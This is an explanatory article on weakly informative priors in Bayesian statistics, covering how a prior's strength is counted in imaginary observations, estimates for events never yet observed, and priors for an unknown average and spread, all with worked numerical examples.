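# Weakly Informative Priors in Bayesian Inference

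## What a prior is and how its strength is counted in observations

Bayesian inference is an approach to statistics that gives an unknown quantity a probability distribution. The analyst starts with a distribution called the prior, which describes how plausible each value is before the new data are considered, then updates it with those data using Bayes' theorem. The choice of prior is the most disputed step of the method, because two analysts with the same data and different priors can reach different answers.

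A weakly informative prior is a compromise in that dispute. It often carries only about as much information as one or two observations, so a moderate amount of data outweighs it. That is still enough to rule out the absurd estimates that very small samples can produce, such as a probability of exactly zero or an infinite effect. Several statistical packages now use such priors by default.

### A parcel on a rough scale

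Suppose someone weighs a parcel on an imprecise scale. Its readings scatter around the true weight with a standard deviation of 50 grams, so about two thirds of them land within 50 grams of the true weight and about 95% within 100 grams. The manufacturer publishes the standard deviation, so only the weight is unknown. Parcels of this sort tend to weigh around 100 grams, though many weigh much more or less.

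The prior is the probability distribution over the parcel's weight before anyone uses the scale. A normal (bell-shaped) curve centred at 100 grams with a standard deviation of 50 grams will do. It puts about 2% of its probability on weights below zero, which are impossible, but the flaw is worth accepting because a normal curve makes the arithmetic much easier.

Now the scale shows 150 grams. The likelihood is how probable that reading is under each possible weight. It is fairly high if the parcel weighs 140 grams and very low if it weighs 20. The maximum likelihood estimate is the weight with the highest likelihood, and it doesn't depend on the prior. For a single reading of 150 grams, the estimate is 150 grams, and for several readings it is their average.

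The posterior is the distribution over the weight after the analyst combines prior and likelihood. Bayes' theorem gives the recipe:

posterior density ∝ prior density × likelihood

The sign ∝ means "proportional to". For each possible weight, the analyst multiplies the prior by the likelihood, then rescales all the products so that the total probability is one. With each curve scaled to peak at 1, the prior is 1 at 100 grams, 0.88 at 125 and 0.61 at 150, while the likelihood at those weights is 0.61, 0.88 and 1. The products are 0.61, 0.78 and 0.61, so the posterior peaks at 125 grams, halfway between the weight the analyst expected and the scale's reading.

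This vocabulary is also standard outside textbooks. The US Food and Drug Administration's draft guidance for drug companies, *Use of Bayesian Methodology in Clinical Trials of Drug and Biological Products* (2026), defines prior, likelihood and posterior in much the same way.

### Estimates at the edge of what is possible

For the parcel, maximum likelihood gives a reasonable answer, the average reading. It goes wrong more often with quantities that have a boundary. *Prior distributions*, a chapter of The BUGS Book, includes the case of a hospital with no deaths in 10 operations. That record is most probable if the mortality rate is exactly zero, so the maximum likelihood estimate implies that the operation cannot kill anyone. This is a degenerate estimate, meaning one that lies at the edge of the possible range because there are too few data to place it elsewhere.

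Small samples produce such estimates because maximum likelihood reproduces the sample, and a small sample often lacks one of the possible outcomes. If the true mortality is 5%, ten operations will pass without a death 60% of the time (0.95^10), and a hundred operations about 0.6% of the time. Estimates of spread have the same problem. If the analyst had one reading from the scale and didn't know its scatter, the best-fitting scatter would be zero, because the reading becomes more probable as the curve centered on it gets narrower. And when one factor happens to sort a small set of cases perfectly into yes and no, the best-fitting effect of that factor is infinite.

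Whether this happens depends on the observed data as well as the sample size. *The prior can generally only be understood in the context of the likelihood* (Gelman, Simpson and Betancourt, 2017) compares two results from 75 trials. The analysis works under practically any prior if there are 40 successes, but the prior must be chosen with great care if all 75 trials succeed.

### The prior as imaginary readings

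A normal prior's strength can be counted in observations because the prior changes the posterior in the same way a reading does. Taking logarithms turns a product of normal curves into a sum of parabolas. If μ is the unknown weight and σ is the standard deviation of the scale's readings, each reading y lowers the log posterior by (y − μ)² / 2σ². A normal prior with centre m and standard deviation ω lowers it by (m − μ)² / 2ω², so when ω equals σ, the prior has the same effect as one reading of m. The parcel's prior was centred on 100 grams with a standard deviation of 50, the same as the scale's, so it counted as one extra reading of 100 grams. This is why the posterior was centred exactly halfway between 100 and 150.

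Such an imaginary data point is a pseudo-observation. A narrower prior amounts to more of them, and their number is

k = σ² / ω²

The posterior is then what the analyst would get by pooling the n real readings with k imaginary ones, all of the latter equal to the prior's centre:

posterior mean = (k × prior centre + n × data mean) / (k + n)

The number k is the prior's effective sample size, the number of real observations that would carry as much information as the prior. The BUGS Book uses the same ratio and suggests checking the result with the person whose judgement the prior expresses. An expert who has given a centre and a range may be surprised to learn that the range implies as much information as data from 200 patients.

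With the prior centre at 100 grams and readings that average 150, the formula gives these estimates:

| Real readings (n) | Prior worth 1 reading | Prior worth 2 readings | Prior worth 50 readings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 125 | 116.7 | 101.0 |
| 5 | 141.7 | 135.7 | 104.5 |
| 10 | 145.5 | 141.7 | 108.3 |
| 100 | 149.5 | 149.0 | 133.3 |

The pull from 150 towards 100 is called shrinkage. Its size depends only on the prior's share of the total count, k / (k + n), where k is the number of readings the prior is worth and n is the number of real readings. For a prior worth one reading, that share is 1 when n is 0, a half when n is 1, a sixth when n is 5 and about 1% when n is 100. Doubling the prior to two readings changes the estimate by more than 8 grams after one real reading, but by only about half a gram after a hundred. An analyst therefore has to think about the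 prior when n is small, but after a hundred readings it hardly matters whether the prior is worth one reading or two.

The prior's half-gram shift is also only a tenth of the standard deviation of the average of 100 readings from this scale, which is 5 grams (50 divided by the square root of 100). After a single reading, the prior moves the estimate by 25 grams, half the standard deviation of one reading. With no readings (n = 0), the formula returns 100, while maximum likelihood gives no estimate.

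In the right-hand column, the prior is worth 50 readings and has a standard deviation of only 7 grams, so ten real readings that average 150 grams move the estimate only to 108.3. The posterior covers roughly 96 to 121 grams, which would leave the analyst nearly certain that the parcel weighs far less than the scale keeps showing. Statisticians call this prior-data conflict, meaning that the data are surprising under every value that is likely under the prior. With a normal prior, the posterior doesn't show the conflict, because the formula averages the prior and the data in the same way however far apart they are.

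*Conjugate Families*, a chapter of the textbook *Bayes Rules!*, uses real data to estimate the average volume of the hippocampus, a part of the brain, among people with a history of concussion. The prior is centred at 6.5 cubic centimetres with a standard deviation of 0.4, and individual volumes have a standard deviation of about 0.5. The prior therefore counts as much as about 1.6 people, the ratio of the two variances (0.25 / 0.16). The sample of 25 college football players has an average of 5.735, which gives a posterior mean of 5.78, with 94% of the weight on the data and 6% on the prior. With three players and the same average, the posterior mean would be about 6.0, and the prior would have a third of the weight.

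### What the count depends on

The count k depends on both the prior and the noise in the measurements. On a worse scale, with a scatter of 500 grams, the same prior for the parcel's weight is worth 100 readings, because each reading is much less informative. In *Bayesian prior elicitation on the efficacy of medical therapies*, a study of drugs for a severe form of Crohn's disease (a chronic inflammation of the gut), the prior for the effect of one drug had a standard deviation of 1.70. That prior would be worth four or five patients if the standard deviation in a new trial were 3.5, and 22 patients if it were 8. An effective sample size is therefore incomplete without the noise level used to calculate it.

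For other kinds of data, a prior's strength is counted in other units. *Posterior mean* (2026), a post on John D. Cook's blog, shows that the estimate is a weighted average of prior and data in three standard models. For a success rate, the usual prior is the beta distribution, which has two settings, a and b, and its weight is a + b trials. For events that occur at some rate over time, such as phone calls, the usual prior is the gamma distribution, and its weight is a length of time. In an example from *Bayes Rules!*, a guess of about five fraud-risk phone calls a day is expressed as a gamma prior equivalent to ten calls in two days. If the next four days had brought eight calls in total, the estimate would have been 18 calls over 6 days, or three a day.

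For a success rate, the number of observations a prior represents depends on where the count starts. A prior that is flat between 0 and 1 has a = 1 and b = 1, so it counts as two trials by Cook's rule, but as zero for an analyst who takes the flat prior to mean knowing nothing. The BUGS Book allows either convention when translating someone's past experience into a prior. The two differ by one success and one failure, which is negligible next to 100 real trials but noticeable next to three.

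Outside these convenient models, the algebra does not give a single count, and a formal definition is more complicated. *Determining the Effective Sample Size of a Parametric Prior* (Morita, Thall and Müller, 2008) proposes one. The basic meaning is still the number of real observations that would provide as much information as the prior.

### From flat priors to specific ones

*How to choose a Bayesian prior* (Healthcare Economist, 2019) summarises a rough ranking of priors by strength published by Andrew Gelman, a statistician who has written much of the literature on weakly informative priors. The ranking's examples assume that the unknown quantity is near 1 in size. For each prior, the table below adds the number of observations it is worth when individual observations have a standard deviation of 1, and the estimates that result from one observation of 2 and from a hundred that average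 2. The notation normal(0, 10) means a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 10.

| Type of prior | Example | Worth in observations | Estimate, n = 1 | Estimate, n = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat | same density everywhere | 0 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| Very vague | normal(0, 1,000,000) | one trillionth | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| Weakly informative, very weak | normal(0, 10) | 0.01 | 1.98 | 2.00 |
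| Weakly informative, generic | normal(0, 1) | 1 | 1.00 | 1.98 |
| Specific | normal(0.4, 0.2) | 25 | 0.46 | 1.68 |

A flat prior gives equal density to every value on a stated scale. On an unbounded scale its total mass is infinite, which makes it improper, and an analyst can use it only if the data give the posterior a finite total mass. Ignorance about location or scale leads to improper priors. A location-invariant prior stays the same when every value shifts by a constant, so it is flat. A scale-invariant prior stays the same when the unit of measurement changes, say from grams to ounces, so its density is proportional to 1 over the value.

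Flat and very vague priors have little effect on the estimated average of a decent number of readings, as the last column of the table shows. With few data they are often a poor choice, although many analysts have considered them safe because they seem to add nothing. A case study in the documentation of Stan, a program for Bayesian computation, simulates five days of a small company's income to estimate how rainfall affects it. The true income on a dry day is 1, in thousands of dollars. The 95% interval for that number runs from −3.0 to 4.1 with flat priors and from −0.6 to 1.6 with normal(0, 1) priors. Five points are still too few to be informative, and the estimated effect of rain has the wrong sign in both versions, but the normal priors reduce its standard deviation from 1.33 to 0.43.

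A flat prior does not discount the extreme values that weak data leave open, and with five points and three unknowns there are many such values. The case study argues that a flat prior drags conclusions towards extreme values because it has infinitely more mass outside any finite interval than inside it. That slightly overstates the effect, since on the parcel problem a flat prior leaves the centre of the posterior exactly at the average reading.

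*Prior distributions for variance parameters in hierarchical models* (Gelman, 2006) gives the definition that most later work uses. A prior is weakly informative if it is proper (its total probability is one) and the analyst has set it up so that its information is "intentionally weaker than whatever actual prior knowledge is available". The concussion prior above is a fair example. The researchers had read that the volume usually lies between 6 and 7 cubic centimetres but had not checked the sources behind that range, so they chose a prior that stretches from 5.7 to 7.3. A commenter on Andrew Gelman's blog does the same with men's heights. A normal distribution with mean 175 centimetres and standard deviation 8 matches the population, but the men in a particular study may differ from the population, so the commenter prefers a standard deviation of 20. By the ratio of the variances, the wider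 prior carries about a sixth of the information.

Often an analyst knows only which values would be absurd. Gelman gives the example of models that estimate effects on a logarithmic scale, with inputs on a standard scale. In most applications, Gelman notes, one can be sure that such an effect is smaller than 10, which would multiply the odds of an outcome by about 22,000. Gelman also treats every such prior as provisional. If the posterior makes no sense, the analyst knew something that the prior left out and should revise the prior to include it.

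The definition refers to the analyst's knowledge and makes no mention of a number of observations. The two can come apart badly. Gelman, Simpson and Betancourt take up a published claim that attractive parents have more daughters. It came from a survey of about 3,000 people, in which the most attractive parents had 8 percentage points more girls than the rest, with a standard error of 3.3 points. Under a flat prior the posterior gives a 99.2% chance that attractive parents really are likelier to have girls. But the share of girls among births is remarkably stable at about 48.5%, and known differences between groups are around half a point or less. Three priors for the difference lead to three quite different readings of the same survey:

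- A flat prior leaves the estimate at 8 points.
- A weakly informative prior, with centre 0 and a standard deviation of half a point, gives 0.2 points.
- A fully informative prior, with a standard deviation of a tenth of a point, gives 0.007 points.

The weakly informative prior is weak by the 2006 definition, because the known facts would justify one five times narrower. Yet by the ratio k = σ² / ω² it is worth about 44 surveys of the same size, or some 130,000 respondents. It dominates because the survey is far too small for an effect of that size. The flat prior, which counts as zero observations, does the most harm, because under it a difference of 8 points is as plausible as a difference of a tenth of a point. "One or two observations" therefore describes a weakly informative prior well where single observations are informative about the quantity, as with the parcel, but poorly where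 each observation carries almost no information.

Nobody has fixed the boundary between weak and strong priors, and *PriorWeaver* (2025), which describes a tool for building priors, notes how little guidance exists on such boundaries. Software developers have had to pick numbers anyway. *Using the spsurv R package for semi-parametric time-to-event analysis* (2026) describes a package for analyzing the time until an event such as death or relapse. Its default prior for the effect of each standardized factor is normal(0, 2), which puts about 95% of the probability between −4 and 4. In a model of risk over time, an effect of 4 multiplies the risk by about 55, so the default excludes very few effects that a doctor would believe. Tightening it to normal(0, 1) would quadruple the number of observations the prior is worth, making the posterior narrower and prior-data conflict more likely. The package's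 documentation recommends refitting the model with normal(0, 4) or normal(0, 10) and checking whether the results change.

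## Estimating a probability when the event has never been seen

For the hospital with no deaths in 10 operations, the maximum likelihood estimate of p, the risk of death in each operation, is zero. Most introductory textbooks then add a 95% interval, which statisticians call the Wald interval. It extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the observed proportion p̂:

p̂ ± 1.96 × √( p̂ (1 − p̂) / n )

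When p̂ is zero, the expression under the square root is also zero, so the interval runs from 0 to 0. Taken literally, this would mean that ten operations had shown the risk to be exactly zero.

Ten operations without a death do not show that the risk is zero, because a risk of 26% would still produce ten survivals about one time in twenty. More generally, the risk p that produces n survivals in a row only 5% of the time is close to 3/n, because the chance of n survivals, (1 − p)^n, is about 0.05 when n × p is about 3. Doctors call this the rule of three and use 3/n as an upper limit on the risk. For ten operations it gives 30%, and the approximation improves as n grows. But a patient choosing between two hospitals needs a single estimate of the risk, and 0% and 30% are both poor estimates.

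### Imaginary successes and failures

The beta distribution, the usual prior for a success rate, has a density at p proportional to

p^(a − 1) × (1 − p)^(b − 1)

The likelihood of s events in n trials is proportional to p^s × (1 − p)^(n − s), which has the same form. Multiplying the two adds the exponents, so the posterior is another beta distribution, with a + s in place of a and b + n − s in place of b. Earlier data would have changed the result in exactly the same way. A Beta(a, b) prior therefore acts like a record of a events and b non-events, and the posterior mean is the proportion in the pooled record:

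estimate = (a + s) / (a + b + n)

This is also the probability that the next trial produces the event.

Suppose the surgeons know that similar operations elsewhere killed about one patient in 20, and decide to count that knowledge as 20 operations. Their prior is Beta(1, 19), and after ten survivals the estimate is 1/30, or 3.3%. As with the parcel, the estimate is a weighted average of the observed death rate and the prior mean, and here the prior has two thirds of the weight. *Bayesian Estimation and Regularization Techniques in Categorical Data Analysis* (2025) sets out this weighted average for several beta priors. *What if we find nothing?* (2025) applies the same model to surveys of distant planets, to work out what astronomers could conclude if they found no sign of life.

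### Three priors for knowing nothing

An analyst with no earlier cases still has to choose a and b. Three choices have long been used to express ignorance. Thomas Bayes and Pierre-Simon Laplace used Beta(1, 1), which is flat between 0 and 1 and counts as two trials. The geophysicist Harold Jeffreys proposed Beta(½, ½), which counts as one. Beta(0, 0), named after the geneticist J. B. S. Haldane, counts as none.

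| | Flat, Beta(1, 1) | Jeffreys, Beta(½, ½) | Haldane, Beta(0, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imaginary trials | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Estimate for 0 in 10 | 0.083 | 0.045 | 0 |
| Estimate for 1 in 10 | 0.167 | 0.136 | 0.100 |
| Estimate for 700 in 1,000 | 0.700 | 0.700 | 0.700 |

The choice of prior makes no practical difference when 700 events occur in 1,000 trials. When none occur in ten trials, the flat prior's estimate is nearly twice that of Jeffreys's prior, and Haldane's prior gives an estimate of zero.

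A flat prior favours no value of p over another, but only on the probability scale. Spreading belief evenly over the odds, p / (1 − p), gives a different prior. Jeffreys's rule gives equivalent priors whether it is applied to the probability or the odds. It makes the prior density proportional to the square root of the Fisher information, which measures how much one trial reveals about p and equals 1 / (p(1 − p)) for a yes-or-no trial. The density rises towards 0 and 1 because a trial does more to separate a 1% risk from a 2% risk than a 50% risk from a 51% risk.

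Jaynes (1968), in *Prior Probabilities*, derived Haldane's prior by imagining a large crowd whose members hold different beliefs about p and all receive the same new evidence. By Bayes' theorem, the evidence multiplies each person's odds by the same factor. Jaynes argued that if the crowd as a whole is completely ignorant, the overall distribution of beliefs should be the same afterwards. The only distribution that stays unchanged when all the odds are multiplied by any constant is the scale-invariant prior of the previous section, with density proportional to 1 over the odds. In terms of p, this density is proportional to 1 / (p(1 − p)), which is Beta(0, 0).

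Jaynes didn't regard the extreme answers from Haldane's prior as a defect. In his example, a chemist finds that a little of the contents of an unlabelled jar dissolves in water, and concludes at once that the rest will too. Haldane's prior gives the same answer, whereas the flat prior gives only a 2/3 chance that the next sample will dissolve.

Haldane's prior fails for the hospital, though. With no deaths in the data, the posterior has infinite mass near zero, so it is improper and gives no interval. The 0 in the table is only what the formula returns. Jaynes noted that Haldane's prior becomes the flat prior after one success and one failure, and concluded that the flat prior suits anyone who already knows that both outcomes are physically possible. Everyone knows that patients can die in surgery, so by Jaynes's own test Haldane's prior is wrong for the hospital and for most other real cases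 of an event not yet seen.

### Laplace's rule of succession

Under the flat prior, the estimate after s events in n trials is (s + 1) / (n + 2). This is Laplace's rule of succession, which can be derived without integrals.

Under a flat prior, p is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, so we can represent it as a random point on a line of length one. Each trial is another random point on the line, and the event happens if that point lands to the left of p. After n trials there are n + 1 points, which divide the line into n + 2 gaps. If the event happened s times, s points lie to the left of p, so s + 1 of the gaps do too. The next point is equally likely to land in any of the gaps, because all the points are random and every ordering of them is equally likely. The probability that it lands to the left of p is therefore (s + 1) / (n + 2), which is 1/12 for the hospital.

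Laplace derived the result by averaging all possible values of p, weighting each by the probability of the record given that value. If the event has happened in all n trials, this average is the integral of p^(n+1) divided by the integral of p^n, which equals (n + 1) / (n + 2).

The famous application is the sunrise. Laplace's *A Philosophical Essay on Probabilities* dates the start of history to 5,000 years, or 1,826,213 days, ago. The sun has risen on every one of those days, so the odds that it will rise tomorrow are 1,826,214 to one. The calculation brought Laplace some ridicule, but he largely retracted it in the next sentence, writing that the number is "incomparably greater" for someone who understands what governs the days and seasons and sees that nothing can now stop it.

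All of the remaining doubt comes from the prior. A flat prior counts as one success and one failure, so the calculation includes one imaginary day on which the sun did not rise. Laplace also mentions that the naturalist Buffon, reasoning differently from the same data, put the chance of no sunrise at 1/2 raised to the number of days in the record, which is a decimal with about 550,000 zeros after the point.

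### Adding two successes and two failures

The Wald interval performs badly even when the count isn't zero. The standard test of an interval is its coverage, the share of repeated samples in which it contains the true value. A 95% interval should manage 95%. Agresti and Coull (1998), in *Approximate is Better than "Exact" for Interval Estimation of Binomial Proportions*, calculated the average coverage of several methods over all values of p:

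| Trials | Wald | Exact (Clopper–Pearson) | Score (Wilson) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 64.1% | 99.0% | 95.5% |
| 15 | 81.9% | 98.0% | 95.3% |
| 50 | 90.1% | 96.9% | 95.2% |
| 100 | 92.2% | 96.5% | 95.1% |

The "exact" interval guarantees at least 95% coverage for every p, but is too wide as a result. The score interval, which Edwin Wilson described in 1927, contains every p that would make the observed proportion unsurprising, given the standard error at that p.

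More data doesn't reliably fix the Wald interval's coverage either. Brown, Cai and DasGupta (2001), in *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion*, consider a true rate of 0.005, which could be a factory's rate of defective parts. Coverage climbs slowly to 94.5% at 591 trials, then drops to 79.2% at 592. The drop comes from samples with exactly one defect, for which the upper end of the interval is about 2.958 / n. That is 0.005006 at 591 trials, just above the true rate, and 0.004997 at 592, just below it. About 15% of samples contain exactly one defect, and at 592 trials all of their intervals miss the true rate.

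Agresti and Coull's remedy is to add two successes and two failures to the data before applying the Wald formula. These numbers come from the midpoint of the 95% score interval, (s + 1.92) / (n + 3.84), which rounds to (s + 2) / (n + 4). This is also the posterior mean under a Beta(2, 2) prior, so the frequentist method gives the same estimate as a prior worth four trials. The adjusted 95% interval has coverage of at least 91.7% for every p with ten trials, and at least 92% with more than ten.

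For no deaths in ten operations, Agresti and Coull's adjusted interval runs from 0 to 33%, after its slightly negative lower limit is raised to zero. The upper limit is 28% for the score interval and 22% for the interval from Jeffreys's prior. Brown and colleagues recommend the score or Jeffreys interval for up to 40 trials. For more than 40, they recommend Agresti and Coull's, because it is the simplest and the three hardly differ at that size.

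The adjustment is much better for constructing an interval than for producing a point estimate. Its midpoint for the hospital is 2/14, or 14%, which is alarmingly high given that all ten patients survived. According to Agresti and Coull's formula, with ten trials the midpoint has a lower average squared error than the raw proportion only if the true rate is between about 19% and 81%.

The coverage averages in the table are also a limited guide to rare events. Agresti and Coull gave every value of p from 0 to 1 equal weight, which amounts to using a flat prior to describe the problems analysts meet. They report similar results with the weight concentrated around 10%, but that is still far from a one-in-a-thousand risk. When p is very close to zero, even the good intervals can have low coverage. Brown and colleagues show that when p is about 0.18 / n, the coverage of the score interval is only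 83.8%, however large n is.

### An event with a chance of one in a million

If an event has a true probability of one in a million, 1,000 trials will produce no occurrences 99.9% of the time. Laplace's rule then gives an estimate of 1/1,002, or about 0.001, which is a thousand times too high. Jeffreys's prior gives about 0.0005, which is five hundred times too high. Laplace's estimate would come within a factor of two of the truth only after half a million trials without an occurrence.

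The flat prior is worth only two trials, but it can outweigh a thousand real ones because one of those two trials is an event. It makes up 0.2% of the pooled trials but contributes one event, whereas 1,000 real trials would contribute 0.001 on average if the true probability were one in a million. When no event has been observed, the estimate is roughly a / n, where a is the number of imaginary events in the prior and n is the number of real trials, so the imaginary non-events hardly matter. *Improved control of Dirichlet location and scale near the boundary* (2024) similarly warns that the prior can dominate once the true probability is around 1/n or smaller.

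The flat prior is also highly informative about rare events. It puts 99% of its probability on rates above one in a hundred and one millionth on rates below one in a million. After the 1,000 clean trials, the posterior still puts 99.9% of its probability on rates above the true rate.

Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, work through a medical case. An established contrast agent, a substance that radiologists inject to make scans clearer, causes a serious reaction in 15 of every 10,000 patients, or 0.15%. Doctors try a new agent on 167 patients and see no reactions. The rule of three allows a risk of up to 1.8%. The estimates depend heavily on the prior:

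| Prior | Imaginary patients | Imaginary reactions | Estimated risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat, Beta(1, 1) | 2 | 1 | 0.59% |
| Jeffreys, Beta(½, ½) | 1 | 0.5 | 0.30% |
| Beta(1, 666), centred on the old risk | 667 | 1 | 0.12% |
| Winkler and colleagues, Beta(0.042, 27.96) | 28 | 0.042 | 0.022% |

With a flat prior, the new agent's estimated risk is four times that of the old one, even though no events have been observed with the new agent. Winkler and colleagues object that flat and Jeffreys priors both put half their probability on risks above 50%, which no radiologist would consider plausible. They also point out that the supposedly uninformative priors give different estimates when there are zero events, which undercuts the claim that any of them is neutral.

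Whether overestimating a risk is cautious depends on what the estimate is for. Smith, a colleague of Winkler's, had a newborn daughter, Casey, who was the first baby to test positive in a screening programme for metabolic disorders, after about 13,000 correct negatives. The disorder affects one baby in 250,000. To find the chance that Casey had it, her parents needed the test's false-positive rate, but nobody had yet seen a false positive. Maximum likelihood estimates that rate as zero, which implies that Casey was certainly ill. The rule of three estimates it as 3/13,000, which makes the chance of illness slightly under 2%. Winkler, Smith and their coauthor used a Beta(1, 999) prior, based on their knowledge of the test and talks with medical experts, and got 5.3%.

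In this case, the "cautious" upper limit on the error rate produced the most reassuring diagnosis. Repeating the calculation with the standard priors shows that the result depends mainly on the number of imaginary false positives in the prior. The flat prior gives 4.9%, close to the experts' answer, although the experts' prior contains 998 more imaginary babies. Jeffreys's prior gives 9.4% because it has half as many imaginary false positives.

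### What analysts use for rare events

The obvious remedy is to build the prior from knowledge of similar events, as Winkler and colleagues did for the contrast agent. They set the prior mean at the old agent's risk and assumed a 95% chance that the new risk was below 0.75%, five times the old one. Both judgements seem mild, but the beta distribution that fits them puts half its probability on risks below one in 500 million, because a is only 0.042 and the density rises steeply towards zero. As a result, 167 patients without an event cut the estimate to a seventh of the old agent's risk. Such a run would happen 78% of the time if the new agent were as dangerous as the old one, so it is only weak evidence that the new agent is safer. With the Beta(1, 666) prior, which has the same mean, the estimate drops only from 0.15% to 0.12%.

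*Improved control of Dirichlet location and scale near the boundary* treats this as a general fault of choosing a beta prior by its mean. For an expected rate of 0.001 and a strength of ten trials, the usual method gives Beta(0.01, 9.99), which puts half its probability below 10^−31. The usual method fails even when the expected rate is exactly right. The paper proposes keeping the strength at ten trials and choosing a and b to maximize the density at the expected rate. This gives roughly Beta(0.23, 9.77), which has half its probability below 0.003 and seems a much better translation of "around one in a thousand, but I'm not sure". The proposed method extends to outcomes with many categories, where weak priors cause another problem that a later section covers.

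Drug safety work mostly relies on the rule of three. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* explains that regulators expect companies to use it for side effects that never appeared in trials, including those doctors report only after the drug is on sale. It concedes that this can make unseen side effects look more common than they are. If a drug's trials included 3,000 patients, the limit is one in 1,000, even for a reaction that affects one patient in 100,000. Tuyl, Gerlach and Mengersen (2009), in *The Rule of Three, its Variants and Extensions*, found that among the common ignorance priors, only the flat prior and one due to Arnold Zellner agree with the rule. They also reject a popular extension that takes three as a reasonable upper limit on the number of future events. Under the flat prior, if a large trial with no events is followed by another of the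 same size, the chance of more than three events in the second is about one in sixteen.

Physicists have the same difficulty when a radiation detector records no counts. Semkow (2023), in *Zero-Class Poisson for Rare-Event Studies*, found no acceptable solution in classical statistics, turned to Bayesian methods, and compared the upper limits that several priors produce.

Some recent work tests whether the probability is below a threshold instead of estimating it. In *Practical Boundary Degeneracy and Reverse-Martingale Limits in Sequential Binary Models* (2026), the analyst fixes a tolerance in advance, say 1%, and stops after enough consecutive non-events to conclude that the probability is below it. A 1% tolerance requires 299 trials. If the true rate is 0.5%, the procedure correctly stops at that point 22% of the time. With a tolerance of 0.5% and a true rate of 1%, it stops wrongly only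 about 0.25% of the time. An unbroken run of non-events can support the conclusion that the probability is small enough to ignore, but never that it is zero. *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (2026) takes a related approach when many outcomes are possible, and bounds the probability of the most likely outcome not yet seen.

Comparing two rare risks is even harder than estimating one. *Comparative safety profiles of dupilumab and nemolizumab in prurigo nodularis* pools trials of two drugs for a chronic itching disease. The trials recorded almost no cases of one side effect, swelling. The Bayesian estimate of the ratio between the two drugs' swelling risks is 1.01, which is close to equal risk, but its 95% interval runs from 0.01 to 102.4, so either drug's risk could be about a hundred times the other's.

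## Estimating an average and a spread from two measurements

The manufacturer of the parcel's scale had published the scatter of its readings. Suppose instead that an old scale with no documentation gives readings of 9.8 and 10.2 grams for the same letter. The analyst has to estimate from these two readings both the letter's true weight μ, which is the average that many readings would settle on, and the standard deviation σ of the readings.

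The usual shortcut treats the estimated spread as the true spread. The average is 10.0, the sample standard deviation is 0.28, and dividing by √2 gives a standard error of 0.2. Going 1.96 standard errors either way gives an interval from 9.6 to 10.4. If many people weighed letters twice and calculated this interval, only 70% of their intervals would contain the true weight, because two readings often land close together by chance, which makes the estimated spread far too small.

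A Bayesian analysis allows for this by treating σ as unknown too, which means that it needs a prior for both quantities.

### Deriving the priors from a shift and a change of unit

Jaynes started from the rule that two people with the same prior information should use the same prior, and asked which changes to a problem would make no difference to someone who knew nothing.

Take the weight first. A second analyst measures from a different zero point, so every weight comes out b grams higher. If that shift altered the prior, the first analyst must have known something about where the weight lay. An ignorant analyst's density f therefore has to satisfy

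f(μ) = f(μ + b)

for every b. Setting μ to zero gives f(b) = f(0), so the density is the same everywhere. This is the location-invariant prior.

For the spread, the second analyst changes the unit, say from grams to ounces. If one old unit makes a new ones, a spread of σ becomes aσ, and a narrow range of width dσ becomes one of width a × dσ. Both analysts use the same function f, and both must give the same range the same probability:

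f(σ) dσ = f(aσ) × a dσ

Cancelling dσ and setting σ to 1 gives f(a) = f(1) / a. Since a can be any positive number, the density is proportional to 1/σ, which is the scale-invariant prior. It gives a spread between 1 and 2 grams the same weight as one between 1 and 2 ounces, or between 1 and 2 tonnes. This is equivalent to a flat prior on the logarithm of σ, as described in the Nuclear TALENT course notes *Assigning probabilities (I)*. The same reasoning applies to other positive quantities with a unit, such as durations.

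Jeffreys had reached 1/σ decades earlier by other arguments. In *Theory of Probability*, he objected to flat priors because physicists often have no reason to prefer a quantity to one of its powers. Some experiments measure the charge of the electron and others its square, and a flat prior on one is not flat on the other. For a positive quantity v, a density proportional to 1/v avoids the problem because it keeps the same form for v², 1/v or any other power of v.

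Jeffreys's second argument compares the prior's mass below and above any given value of σ. If σ has a unit, the prior can only be a power of σ, since something like the sine of a length has no meaning. With a flat prior, or any power greater than −1, the mass below a value such as 5 grams is finite and the mass above it is infinite, so the analyst is certain that σ exceeds 5 grams. The same holds for 5 million grams. With a power less than −1, the analyst is certain that σ is smaller than any chosen value. Both masses are infinite only when the power is exactly −1. The prior then doesn't determine how likely σ is to be on either side of the value, and Jeffreys thought a prior expressing complete ignorance should have this property.

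Awkwardly, the prior 1/σ gives any finite range of σ, such as 0.1 to 10 grams, probability zero, because the range has finite mass and the total mass is infinite. Jeffreys replied that a probability of zero does not make something impossible. *Harold Jeffreys's Theory of Probability Revisited* (2008) regards this reply as avoiding the difficulty, and criticises Jeffreys for missing the distinction between proper and improper priors. The number of readings the analyst needs depends on whether the prior is proper.

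### One reading, then two

With a single reading x, the posterior is the prior 1/σ times one normal curve:

(1/σ) × (1/σ) exp( −(x − μ)² / 2σ² )

Integrating this over σ gives a density for the weight proportional to 1/|μ − x|. The density peaks at the reading x, but it has infinite mass both near x and far from it. Integrating over μ instead gives 1/σ, which is what the analyst started with. The posterior is therefore improper, and no interval exists.

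This is a better answer than the maximum likelihood estimate, which puts the scatter at zero after a single reading. One reading contains no information about how much readings vary, and Jeffreys worked through the case to check that the method fails when the data cannot determine the scatter.

An improper prior thus has a minimum sample size. Bernardo (1997) argues that any method of deriving such priors should first guarantee a proper posterior at the smallest usable sample, and that analysts must check this each time. He cites a report by George Casella about people who skipped this check and used standard ignorance priors in Gibbs sampling, which explores a posterior by drawing random values from it. They obtained attractive plots of posteriors that did not exist. Their model was for differences between groups, where the 1/σ prior fails no matter how much data there is.

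Two different readings are enough for the letter. Let m be their midpoint, 10.0, and let d be half the gap between them, 0.2. The posterior is now proportional to

(1/σ³) exp( −(d² + (μ − m)²) / σ² )

and adding up over σ gives a density for the weight proportional to

1 / (d² + (μ − m)²)

This is a Cauchy distribution, or t distribution with one degree of freedom. Half of its probability lies within d of the centre, so the true weight lies between the two readings with probability ½, whatever the readings are. A 95% interval must extend 12.706 times d on each side of the centre, which gives 10 ± 2.54, or about 7.5 to 12.5 grams. This is more than six times as wide as the shortcut's interval.

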